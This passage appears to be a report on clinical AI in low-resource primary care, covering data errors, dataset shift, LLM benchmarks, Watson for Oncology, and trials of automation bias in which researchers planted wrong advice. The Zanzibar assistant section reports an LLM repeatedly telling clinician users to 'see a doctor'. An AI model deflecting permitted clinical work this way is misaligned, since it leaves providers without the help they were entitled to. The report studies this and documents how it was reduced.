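A complete record can also be out of date. *Factors Influencing Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Systems* covers HIV records in 50 Rwandan health facilities. Staff had filled in most items more than 85% of the time, and the date of the last visit more than 99% of the time. But only two facilities reached the 85% score that the researchers considered good for how well electronic records matched paper ones. Facilities where the system ran more reliably scored higher. Donors have put a lot of money into HIV programmes, so records of ordinary outpatient visits may well be worse.

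### Rounded blood pressures

Some errors can be detected statistically. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* (von Dadelszen, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) examined readings from 51,875 women in six African and South Asian countries, many of them in rural areas. Staff read each blood pressure from a digital display and typed it into an app. If nobody rounded, about 10% of the values would end in 0 and 10% in 5. The actual shares were 14.2% and 10.8%, which implies that staff rounded roughly 6% of the values.

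These were trained research staff who took at least two readings per visit. Routine staff probably round more, especially if they read the pressure from a scale. *End digit preference in blood pressure measurement in a hypertension specialty clinic* (Ayodele, Okunola and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier reports, mostly from outside Africa, in which 22% to 90% of readings ended in 0. Well-equipped hospitals have similar problems. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* estimates that staff in Oxford's hospitals wrongly recorded 11.3% of temperatures as exactly 36.0 °C and rounded about 2% of blood pressures to the nearest 10.

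An error of a few points in a blood pressure reading matters most near a threshold. In some of the trials that von Dadelszen and colleagues analysed, community health workers were meant to refer a woman if her systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was 140 or more. A worker who types 140 instead of 137 sends her on an unnecessary journey, and one who types 138 instead of 142 misses a referral she should have had. The researchers found signs that staff favoured some values near thresholds and avoided others. These signs also appeared in a purely observational study, where no action depended on the reading, so reluctance to refer can't be the whole explanation.

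Averaging two readings brought the share ending in 0 back to about 10%, but this mostly hides the rounding rather than correcting it, because the average of one rounded and one accurate reading still contains half the error. Von Dadelszen and colleagues recommend devices that send readings straight to the record, which would stop the rounding but not errors in the device itself. In their data, 6.6% of diastolic readings (the lower number) were exactly 62, which they attribute to a fault in how the devices calculate diastolic pressure.

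### Diagnoses that no test confirmed

Many prediction models learn from the diagnosis in the record, which is often a clinician's untested judgement. In the Kano study, physicians missed most of the patients whose laboratory tests showed anaemia. A model trained on those physicians' diagnoses would learn to classify similar patients as not anaemic. It would still score well on other records from the same physicians, because those would contain the same mistake.

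In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests. Hospitals had missed many cases early in the pandemic, so a patient without a diagnosis might still have been infected. The researchers therefore used 114,957 pre-pandemic visits to Oxford's hospitals as their uninfected cases, since none of those patients could have had the disease. This method doesn't work for malaria or pneumonia, because no hospital records predate those diseases.

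### How a clinic can differ from the training data

Dataset mismatch, the poor fit between a model's training data and a clinic, can take several forms.

A shift in case mix means that a clinic's patients differ from those the model was trained on. They may be younger or sicker, or the disease may be more or less common among them. For example, a model trained on all emergency department patients learns to tell pneumonia from problems such as a broken leg, but a nurse in malaria season needs to tell it from other causes of fever.

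After a shift in measurement, the same patient would have a different record, since the clinic may use other units or an older device. The meaning of a blank can also differ between sites. In a hospital where nurses measure oxygen only in children who look ill, a blank suggests that the child looked well, so a model trained there will predict a lower risk. In a health post without an oximeter, the reading is blank however ill the child looks, but the model will still lower the predicted risk.

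A shift in treatment practice, where the same patient would receive different care, affects models that predict outcomes as well as models that copy doctors' decisions. In the Rwandan ePOCT+ study, few of the children whom nurses referred for admission reached a hospital, so a model trained there to predict admission would predict a low risk for many very sick children.

### One sign in two seasons

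A single sign of malaria can illustrate the effect of case mix. Suppose 90% of infected patients have the sign (its sensitivity) and 80% of uninfected patients don't (its specificity). The table uses the 2.6% malaria rate from Kano's dry months and an assumed 30% for a rainy season.

| Of 1,000 patients | Rainy season, 30% infected | Dry season, 2.6% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients with the sign | 270 of 300 | 23 of 26 |
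| Uninfected patients with the sign | 140 of 700 | 195 of 974 |
| Share of patients with the sign who are infected | 66% | 11% |
| Share of patients without the sign who are infected | 5% | 0.3% |

The sign works equally well in both seasons. But a model trained on rainy-season data would give every patient with the sign a 66% risk of malaria all year, and in the dry season it would be wrong about most of them. Using a dry-season model in the rainy season may be more dangerous, because it would rate patients without the sign as almost certainly well when one in 20 of them has malaria.

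If the new prevalence is known, a simple formula corrects the prediction:

new odds = predicted odds × (new odds of disease ÷ old odds of disease)

A risk of 66% is odds of 270/140, or 1.93. The overall odds of disease fell from 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, to 0.026/0.974, or 0.0267. Adjusting the odds of 1.93 for this change gives 1.93 × 0.0267 ÷ 0.429 = 0.12, which is a risk of 0.12/1.12, or 11%.

The formula assumes that infected patients have the sign equally often in both places, and that uninfected patients do too. If most uninfected patients in the dry season have another fever that also causes the sign, specificity might drop to 50%. The true risk would then be under 5%, but the formula would still give 11%. The formula also fails if staff measure the sign differently. It also requires the true prevalence, which a clinic can't get from unconfirmed diagnoses.

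Even when its assumptions hold, the formula doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

### COVID-19 models from Oxford in two Vietnamese hospitals

Yang and colleagues found that their Oxford models performed worse in Vietnam than in the UK. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. When the models used only measurements that both countries recorded, they scored between 0.76 and 0.82 at four groups of UK hospitals. The version that did best in Vietnam, a small neural network, scored 0.58 at a hospital for infectious diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 at one in Hanoi.

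Between 4% and 12% of the UK patients had COVID-19, compared with 75% in Ho Chi Minh City and 65% in Hanoi. In Ho Chi Minh City, the model flagged 91% of the patients with COVID-19 and 86% of those without it. These figures imply that about 76% of flagged patients had the disease, barely more than the 75% of all patients who had it. The flag was therefore almost useless, but it would have seemed accurate to anyone who checked only how often it was right.

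Yang and colleagues then tried two remedies. They fine-tuned the Oxford model, which means continuing its training on a small amount of Vietnamese data, and they trained new models on Vietnamese data alone.

| Model | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
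| New model, trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| New model, trained in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

The researchers kept 60% of a hospital's patients for testing and trained a model on the remaining 700 or so. It outperformed a model trained on more than 115,000 Oxford visits. Fine-tuning was clearly better than training from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City but not in Hanoi. The models trained from scratch also did worse at the other Vietnamese hospital than at their own, so a model trained in the same country may still fit a hospital poorly.

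None of the models in Vietnam came close to 0.8. Part of the original drop was probably due to harder cases. The Vietnamese hospitals took severely ill patients, and those without COVID-19 usually had another infection, such as bacterial pneumonia. The small amount of local data may also have limited the new models' performance.

Errors in the records added to the difficulty. The lowest haemoglobin in the Vietnamese data was 11 grams per litre, a level few people could survive. Yang and colleagues suspect a typing error or a mix-up of units, since 11 grams per decilitre would be close to normal. They left such values in to test how the models performed on real data. Software can easily flag a value like this, but a blood pressure rounded to 140 is harder to detect because it is plausible.

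These models are now outdated, and specialist hospitals are very different from rural clinics. Also, not every model performs this badly on a new population. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* compares an X-ray model trained on Vietnamese images with an earlier one trained elsewhere. The Vietnamese-trained model scored 0.668 and the earlier one 0.653, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many abnormal images a model finds with how many of its alarms are right. The two teams may not have used the same test images, so even this small difference is uncertain.

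### African exam questions

LLMs learn from text rather than from one hospital's patients, but most of the medical text describes care in rich countries. In *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters using over 15,000 questions from 16 African countries. They tested 30 models on the multiple-choice questions that medical school professors had supplied.

GPT-4o did best on the African questions, answering 79% correctly, but it scored 8.9 percentage points higher on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 5.6 points. Models did relatively well in specialties such as rheumatology and kidney disease but were weaker in paediatrics, infectious diseases and obstetrics, which make up much of a rural clinic's work.

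The African exams may be harder, so the gap is not a clean measure of dataset mismatch. The models did better on questions that named an African place, though trainees had written most of them. Olatunji and colleagues call this finding counter-intuitive and do not explain it. More than 60% of the professors' questions came from West Africa, and all were in English.

Model size affected scores more than geography did. Models with under ten billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which might run on a clinic's own computer without internet access, mostly scored between 40% and 60%. Versions with extra training on medical text did worse than general models of similar size. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 56% with GPT-3.5 to 79% with GPT-4o, so today's models would probably do better.

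### Cases written by Kenyan nurses

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used short patient descriptions written by 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties instead of exam questions, which come with answer options and all the necessary facts. Five LLMs and 51 clinicians wrote advice for a sample of 507 cases. Six Kenyan family physicians then rated the advice from 1 to 5 without being told who had written it.

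The LLMs averaged 4.25 to 4.72 for agreement with guidelines, and the clinicians averaged 2.86. For including everything critical, the LLMs scored 4.16 to 4.68 and the clinicians 2.58. The clinicians did best on avoiding bias and on fit with local culture and resources, where they scored 4.33, but OpenAI's o3 scored 4.86 on local fit. On this evidence, an LLM trained mostly on Western text can still give advice that Kenyan doctors find suitable.

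However, the comparison was tilted towards the LLMs. The paper's introduction describes the clinicians as nurses and clinical officers, but according to its methods section all 51 were medical graduates, more than half with under a year's experience. They wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who knew the basics, and their median answer was 100 words. The LLMs were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines, and their median answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. The raters also agreed poorly with each other, with scores from −0.10 to 0.55 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), depending on which quality they were rating and whose answers.

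Nurses submitted 7,606 cases, but a third were excluded before sampling, partly because clinicians rejected incomplete ones. The cases given to the LLMs therefore had few of the gaps that are normal in clinic records. Mwaniki and colleagues also warn against reading the scores as proof of better care, since a clinician's short answer may reflect what they know the patient can afford.

In Kano, much of the advice an LLM generated from ordinary notes was unhelpful, but replacing the community health extension workers' observations with the physicians' improved it only slightly.

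### Watson for Oncology

Mismatches in treatment practice are harder to detect, because advice can be medically sound but unsuitable for the local setting. The best-known case is Watson for Oncology, a decision support system that IBM sold to cancer hospitals in the 2010s. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, trained it, so its recommendations reflected how one rich American hospital treated cancer. Hospitals across Asia compared these recommendations with their own doctors' decisions.

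*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* summarises studies in which Watson agreed with doctors on 93% of breast cancer cases in India, 76% in Thailand and 79% in China, and on more than 90% of lung cancer cases in all three countries. Disagreements in Thailand often came from regional guidelines, while the main reason for those in China was money.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital, the overall agreement rate of 91% hid a rate of only 72% for stage II rectal cancer. In *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) found 73% agreement among 165 patients with advanced lung cancer in Beijing. They single out two alternative drugs, including icotinib, which a Chinese company developed.

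Some of the variation is probably due to chance. A Thai study of 590 patients found 56% agreement for cervical cancer in past cases and 78% in new ones, while agreement for ovarian cancer fell from 79% to 63%. With nine cancers and two sets of cases, the figures are based on an average of only 33 patients each.

These agreement rates do not show whether the local doctor or the system was right when they disagreed, or whether patients lived longer. The doctor may have known that the family could not pay for the American treatment, or may not have kept up with the evidence. Even at a hospital with 90% agreement, the remaining 10% might have been mostly poorer patients, for whom advice from New York was least useful.

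Rural clinics face the same problem with more ordinary treatments. In Pinggu, for example, Brilliant Doctor suggested CT scans, which was sound advice for a hospital but not for a rural clinic.

### Testing and recalibrating on local patients

The obvious safeguard is to test a model on local patients before anyone relies on it. For LLMs, *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the test questions from Kenya's guidelines for dispensaries and health centres. This would at least show whether a model's answers follow the national guidelines.

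Testing on real patients takes more work. If 2.6% of patients have malaria, a ministry checking whether a model detects it would have to test about 1,900 people to find 50 who are infected. That would take more than 150 days at a facility with the African average of 12.5 outpatients a day. If the model then caught 45 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 79% to 96%. Several clinics would have to share the testing, and they would need to be similar enough for the combined result to be meaningful.

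A ministry can also use local results to recalibrate a model, so that its predicted risks match the observed rates. If a model predicts a 5% risk of hospital admission for each of 200 children, about ten should be admitted. If 24 are admitted, the observed rate is 12%, and multiplying the predicted odds by 2.6 corrects the prediction for these children. The same adjustment may suit children at other levels of risk, but that needs to be checked.

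A model can also be well calibrated over a whole year but give the wrong risk in each season. With equal numbers of patients in the two malaria seasons, 47% of all patients with the sign are infected. A model that gave each of them a 47% risk would appear well calibrated in an annual check, but the true risk is 66% in one season and 11% in the other. Recalibrating by season would fix this.

A model for rural clinics should preferably predict an outcome that does not depend on transport, such as whether a child is still ill a week later. If 100 children all need a hospital and only 15 reach one, a model recalibrated to local admissions will estimate a 15% risk for such children. Its predictions will match the records, but clinicians who follow them will send too few children to hospital.

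### Guidelines and drug lists in the prompt

An LLM's free-text advice is hard to recalibrate, so developers usually add local information to the prompt, the text the model receives with each question. Some use retrieval, in which software searches a library of guidelines for passages that match the question and adds them to the prompt automatically. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested this approach in an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs entirely on an Android phone and draws on 87 documents split into 63,650 passages.

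The search worked well, but the passages it retrieved did not improve the small model's answers on average, and they made larger models' answers worse. Answers were specific and practical when the library contained the right passage, but vague when it didn't. The library also includes British guidelines alongside those of Tanzania and Zanzibar, so a search could return advice meant for British hospitals.

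Changing the standing instructions helped more. About a third of the model's answers had included advice to "see a doctor", although the users were the ones providing care. Instructions to treat the user as a clinician and recommend first-line treatment before suggesting referral cut that share to 3%, with almost no increase in unsafe answers.

Another LLM graded most of these answers, which limits how much readers should trust the results. Ren compared its grades with physicians' and found that when physicians judged that an answer had failed a criterion, the LLM gave the same verdict only 68% of the time. A planned field test did not take place. The team also withdrew a version with Swahili instructions because nobody had evaluated it. This was sensible, but it leaves out the language most people in Zanzibar speak.

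Lists of drugs and tests are simpler to add and probably worth including in any prompt, but they do not guarantee good advice. The instructions in Kano listed the clinic's seven tests, and the LLM still recommended many unhelpful ones. A national list shows only what a clinic is allowed to stock, so an LLM that relied on it could recommend drugs that had run out. Somebody at the clinic would have to keep the list current.

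### Training on local records

The Vietnamese results support using local training data, and data from a few hundred patients were enough to help. But a model trained on local clinicians' decisions also learns their mistakes. In the ePOCT+ studies, clinicians providing usual care prescribed antibiotics in about 70% of visits. A model trained to imitate them would match practice in those clinics, but it would also recommend antibiotics for most children with a cold.

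Better training data would come from patients whose true condition had been checked. A ministry could offer laboratory tests to a random sample of patients, regardless of what the clinician suspected, and phone them a week later. The sample would also provide the prevalence for the correction formula, a test of the model and a measure of how often clinicians miss a disease. Sampling would cost more than reusing old records, but a few hundred confirmed cases are probably more useful than many thousands of unchecked diagnoses.

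## Experiments on whether doctors notice wrong AI advice

Better local data can make wrong AI advice rarer, but clinicians will still have to notice the errors that remain. The Kenyan trial could not measure automation bias, but researchers can do so in an experiment by planting errors in the advice and seeing which doctors repeat them. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, has led two such trials and an earlier one on how much AI advice helps. Doctors diagnosed much better with an LLM than without one, but they did worse when some of its advice was wrong.

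### Errors planted in three of six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI*, reports a trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to check the output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources whenever they wanted. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify.

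Physicians who received advice without planted errors averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained the errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the diagnosis physicians considered most likely, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These two results overlap heavily because the overall score depends a lot on whether the doctor named the right illness. Under the registered scoring rules, the best answer for the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points, while each correct supporting or opposing finding earned one. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an AEA RCT Registry entry from before the trial, had given that diagnosis only two points.

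The averages also understate the loss in the three flawed cases, which was about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

### Fourteen points compared with what?

The abstract of a later talk, Qazi's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, says that accuracy dropped by 14 points "relative to unassisted physicians", which misdescribes the comparison group. No group worked without AI. Both the paper's abstract and the registry entry state that the comparison group had ChatGPT-4o's advice without planted errors.

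The difference matters because a doctor can lose points without being misled. Suppose a doctor would score 60% on a hard case alone and 90% with correct advice. If she receives wrong advice, recognises the error and ignores it, she scores 60%. She has shown no automation bias, but her score is 30 points lower than it would have been with correct advice. The 14-point loss combines the harm from believing wrong advice with the lack of correct advice, and the trial cannot separate them.

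Experiments that also measured unassisted performance suggest that believing wrong advice does reduce clinicians' accuracy. McKnight's Senior Living describes one in which clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time on their own. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one. Showing explanations with the biased predictions recovered only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy below the unassisted level.

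Doctors may be misled just as easily by wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### A large benefit in the earlier trial

The team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did have a group without AI. The researchers trained 60 physicians, then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources with or without an LLM. Among the 58 who finished, the average score was 71.4% with the LLM and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

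The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so those physicians must have rejected or overlooked some good advice. But physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to a LUMS statement, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the AI missed.

Both groups in the trial that found a 27.5-point gain had the training, and only access to the LLM differed, though Qazi credits the gain to the training in a talk. Sánchez notes that the planted-error trial also had no untrained group. Neither trial can therefore show whether 20 hours of training makes doctors better at using AI or at catching its mistakes.

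The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. In the United States, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found little difference between the scores of physicians with GPT-4 (76%) and without it (74%). These physicians had no comparable training, and their higher scores without AI may have left less room for improvement.

An LLM can help on average and still do serious harm when it is wrong. The 27.5-point gain already includes the effect of any mistakes the LLM made on those cases. If wrong advice lowers a case's score by 28 points and occurs in 8% of cases, roughly the share of harmful replies in the Kenyan safety review, the average score falls by only about two points. A large average benefit could easily hide this loss, even though the loss would fall entirely on one patient in 12.

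### A traffic light from three models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to reduce this harm in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted as a preprint in June 2026. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test questions, and a coloured light with a percentage for each piece of advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than the physicians who saw only the advice.

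According to a copy of the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software averages the ratings to set the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

The table uses made-up ratings and assumes that ChatGPT answers 90% of the test questions correctly.

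| Advice | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with two low ratings | 40% | 50% | 95% | 62% | Red |
| Right, but the case is difficult | 85% | 85% | 90% | 87% | Red |
| Wrong, with one lower rating | 75% | 100% | 100% | 92% | Orange |
| Wrong, with no low ratings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |

Advice with an average rating of 87% gets a red light, although it would be right 87 times in 100 if the ratings were well calibrated. Averaging can also hide one model's warning, as in the third row.

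The situation in the last row is the most dangerous. The models' mistakes are not independent, because the models were trained on much of the same text and are given the same case. All three will therefore probably miss the same error more often than the one time in 125 expected if each independently missed one error in five. In the invented Pinggu case, the doctor's note left out the man's sweating and his pain when walking uphill. All three models could reasonably rate gastritis as likely, and the light might be orange or green even though the man was having a heart attack.

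GPT-5.1 also rates its own advice. In the trial, the researchers inserted the errors, so the altered advice presumably differed from what GPT-5.1 would have written, which would make a low rating more likely. In a clinic, the model would have made the error itself and would probably rate the advice highly. The light may therefore catch fewer errors in clinics than it did in the trial.

The abstract does not break down the 7.6-point gain by case, so physicians may have improved mostly on the flawed cases or on all six. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so either could have produced the gain. The result is promising, but small gains from prompts like these can disappear in larger trials. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes prompts in medical records that improved adherence to a diabetes guideline by about 5 points in two pilot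 clinics but had no effect in the full trial.

### Whether to show the advice before or after the clinician's plan

Another way to reduce automation bias is to have clinicians commit to a plan before they see the AI's advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, summarises a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Both laypeople and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first.

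Deferring more to advice can help when the advice is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US physicians to see advice from a customised GPT-4 before or after writing their own answers. The average score was 85% with the advice first and 82% with it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who had not yet seen the advice scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that matter most for treatment, the advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone scored close to 90%, so this trial favoured physicians who followed the advice.

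Whether clinicians should see the AI's advice before or after writing their own plan depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seeing it first raises a clinician's score by 3 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 points when it is wrong. The two orders break even when 3 × (1 − w) = 20 × w, where w is the share of wrong advice, so w = 3/23, or about 13%. Above that share, clinicians would do better to write their own plan first. For comparison, about 40% of the recommendations with a clear direction in Kano were unhelpful. The better order might also differ by type of decision, since a few fatal mistakes can outweigh many small improvements.

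Showing the advice second has another drawback, because the clinician's plan can influence the model. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Its list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. As in Pinggu, such agreement could make a clinician more confident in a mistake. Developers could avoid this by first sending the model only the symptoms and findings, then adding the clinician's diagnosis and plan after it has replied.

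AI Consult and the Kano tool already show their advice after the clinician has written at least part of a plan. The CHEWs in Kano still followed unhelpful recommendations almost as often as helpful ones, so showing the advice second is not enough to prevent this.

### Fewer alerts and typed reasons

Clinicians have less reason to read alerts that are usually wrong. Sánchez describes a commercial model that hospitals across the United States used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it in 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Fewer false alerts would save time and probably lead clinicians to take the rest more seriously. In Anhui, doctors corrected most of the prescriptions that the software rated high-risk but few of the others.

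Removing alerts also carries a risk, because clinicians may take silence as reassurance. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening specialists read images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they detected a median of 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that wrongly marking a child's record green could be worse than having no software. A clinic that reduces its alerts should therefore show which problems the software does not check, and avoid a green tick that seems to approve the whole plan.

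Some designs require clinicians to give a reason before overriding an alert. None of these experiments tested this requirement, which could easily backfire. If rejecting advice takes a typed sentence and accepting it takes one click, a tired nurse has an incentive to accept it. A similar burden may explain why the CHEWs in Kano reported almost no errors. Requiring an equally short answer for accepting and rejecting would at least remove this incentive. A menu with options such as "drug out of stock", "patient declined" and "examination suggests otherwise" would take seconds, and the answers would help developers fix the advice.

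A typed reason is most useful where a mistake could do serious harm. If a nurse saw 60 patients a day and 24 triggered red alerts, the 40% rate seen at Penda, typing reasons would take her eight minutes a day at 20 seconds per alert. That seems reasonable for dangerous drugs and missed referrals, but not for every missing temperature reading.

### From six written cases to 60 patients a day

The physicians in the Pakistani trials had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A nurse who sees 60 patients in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including the examination, the prescription and the paperwork. According to an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure probably makes errors from automation bias worse. Many rural clinics are quieter, but a nurse there still has to gather the findings that a written case supplies. If she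 doesn't count a child's breaths, she has no breathing rate to check the AI's advice against.

Nurses also have less training than the physicians, and experienced clinicians seem less likely to be misled by wrong advice. In the skin experiment, experienced primary care physicians were equally accurate when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. Sánchez also describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Neither study included nurses, but a rural nurse is likely to find it harder than a physician to recognise a bad suggestion about an unfamiliar illness.

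Working alone could make doctors less likely to notice wrong AI advice. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany said that having few colleagues to consult made LLMs more useful but also increased the risk of accepting suggestions without enough checking.

Other differences may make the results look worse than they would in a clinic. Half of the advice in one group was wrong, far more than in the Kenyan safety review. Errors would affect fewer patients in practice, although clinicians who rarely see a mistake may also stop looking for one. Also, if the software recommends home treatment for a limp child who won't drink, a nurse looking at the child may distrust it when a doctor reading the case on a screen would not.

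*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in routine care, found no sign that doctors copied the LLM. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. But doctors could still have followed bad advice for a few patients without changing the notes much on average.

The Pakistani trials also scored diagnoses and next steps rather than prescriptions, while the most common errors in the Kenyan review involved drugs. A nurse may spot a wrong dose of a familiar antibiotic but miss a wrong diagnosis, or the reverse. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested treatment decisions by 92 physicians, but it compared GPT-4 with conventional resources rather than right advice with wrong advice.

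The direction of the Pakistani result probably applies to rural nurses, but the 14 points should not be used as an estimate for them. A study using the Kano design could provide a better estimate. Nobody carried out the CHEWs' plans in Kano, so researchers could plant errors in the advice without putting patients at risk. They would also need a group that receives no advice, to separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of good advice.

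### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software may become worse at working without it, which matters in a clinic where the power or network often fails. Sánchez found direct evidence of this only in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Researchers at four Polish centres compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

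The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors but had no comparison group, so a change in patients could explain some or all of the fall. Spotting growths on a screen is also very different from choosing a treatment. For a newly trained nurse, the greater risk may be never learning to reason through a case herself, though software could also teach her to do so. At Penda, clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time, but nobody tested whether they still made fewer mistakes without it.

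## Approval, audit and monitoring of tools in use

Experiments can show how easily wrong advice misleads doctors, but a health ministry still has to decide whether to allow a particular tool in its clinics and notice if the tool later gets worse. The safest approach is to expose patients to the tool in stages, because each stage can reveal problems that the previous one could not.

### Five steps from written cases to routine use

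Written cases from local clinics are the cheapest way to test a tool. They can include emergencies that a clinic sees only once a year, and developers can rerun them after every change to the tool. Each case needs several runs, because an LLM can give different answers to identical input. If it gives dangerous advice on a case in 1 of 20 runs on average, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem.

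Before release, staff should also use the software the way a clinician would. Korom and colleagues describe a fault in AI Consult that Penda found this way, and that doctors who only read the advice as text would have missed. When a clinician closed a red window while typing, the software checked the unfinished note, which could open another red window.

The second step is silent running, in which the tool receives real notes but nobody in the clinic sees its advice. This tests the tool on notes with their usual gaps and shows how many alerts a clinic would get. Reviewers can also check what happened to patients whose visits the tool marked green. Silent running can't show whether clinicians would follow the advice or be misled by it.

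A silent run also raises an ethical problem. In Penda's 2025 study, a clinician in the comparison group could not see the red alerts for a patient who later died. Anyone planning a silent run should decide beforehand whether a doctor will watch for life-threatening alerts and phone the clinic.

The third step is a supervised rollout. During the first month of the 2025 study, Penda's staff observed clinicians in every clinic and found that many were getting the advice late because response times rose sharply with the number of requests sent at once. Earlier testing had not revealed this problem. Supervising a few clinics can reveal such faults within weeks, but those clinics see too few patients for rare harm to show up. Clinicians may also be more careful while being watched.

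A randomised trial, the fourth step, is the best way to find out whether patients do better with the tool than without it. But a trial tests one version of the tool in one group of clinics, and even the Kenyan trial of more than 9,000 patients was too small to rule out rare harm.

The last step, continuing audit, can detect problems that appear after the trial, such as those caused by an outdated guideline or a new model. Without a comparison group, however, an audit cannot show whether patients would have done better without the tool.

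### Does an LLM's advice to a clinician count as a medical device?

If a tool counts as a medical device, its developer usually needs a regulator's permission. *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a notice from South Africa's health products regulator, SAHPRA, has the clearest rule on which tools count. A general-purpose LLM is not a medical device, but it becomes one when a developer adapts it to a medical purpose, even if only by adding instructions to the prompt. AI Consult and the Kano tool are both adapted this way, so they would be devices in South Africa. A nurse who put the same question to an ordinary chatbot would presumably not be using a device, though she might get the same advice.

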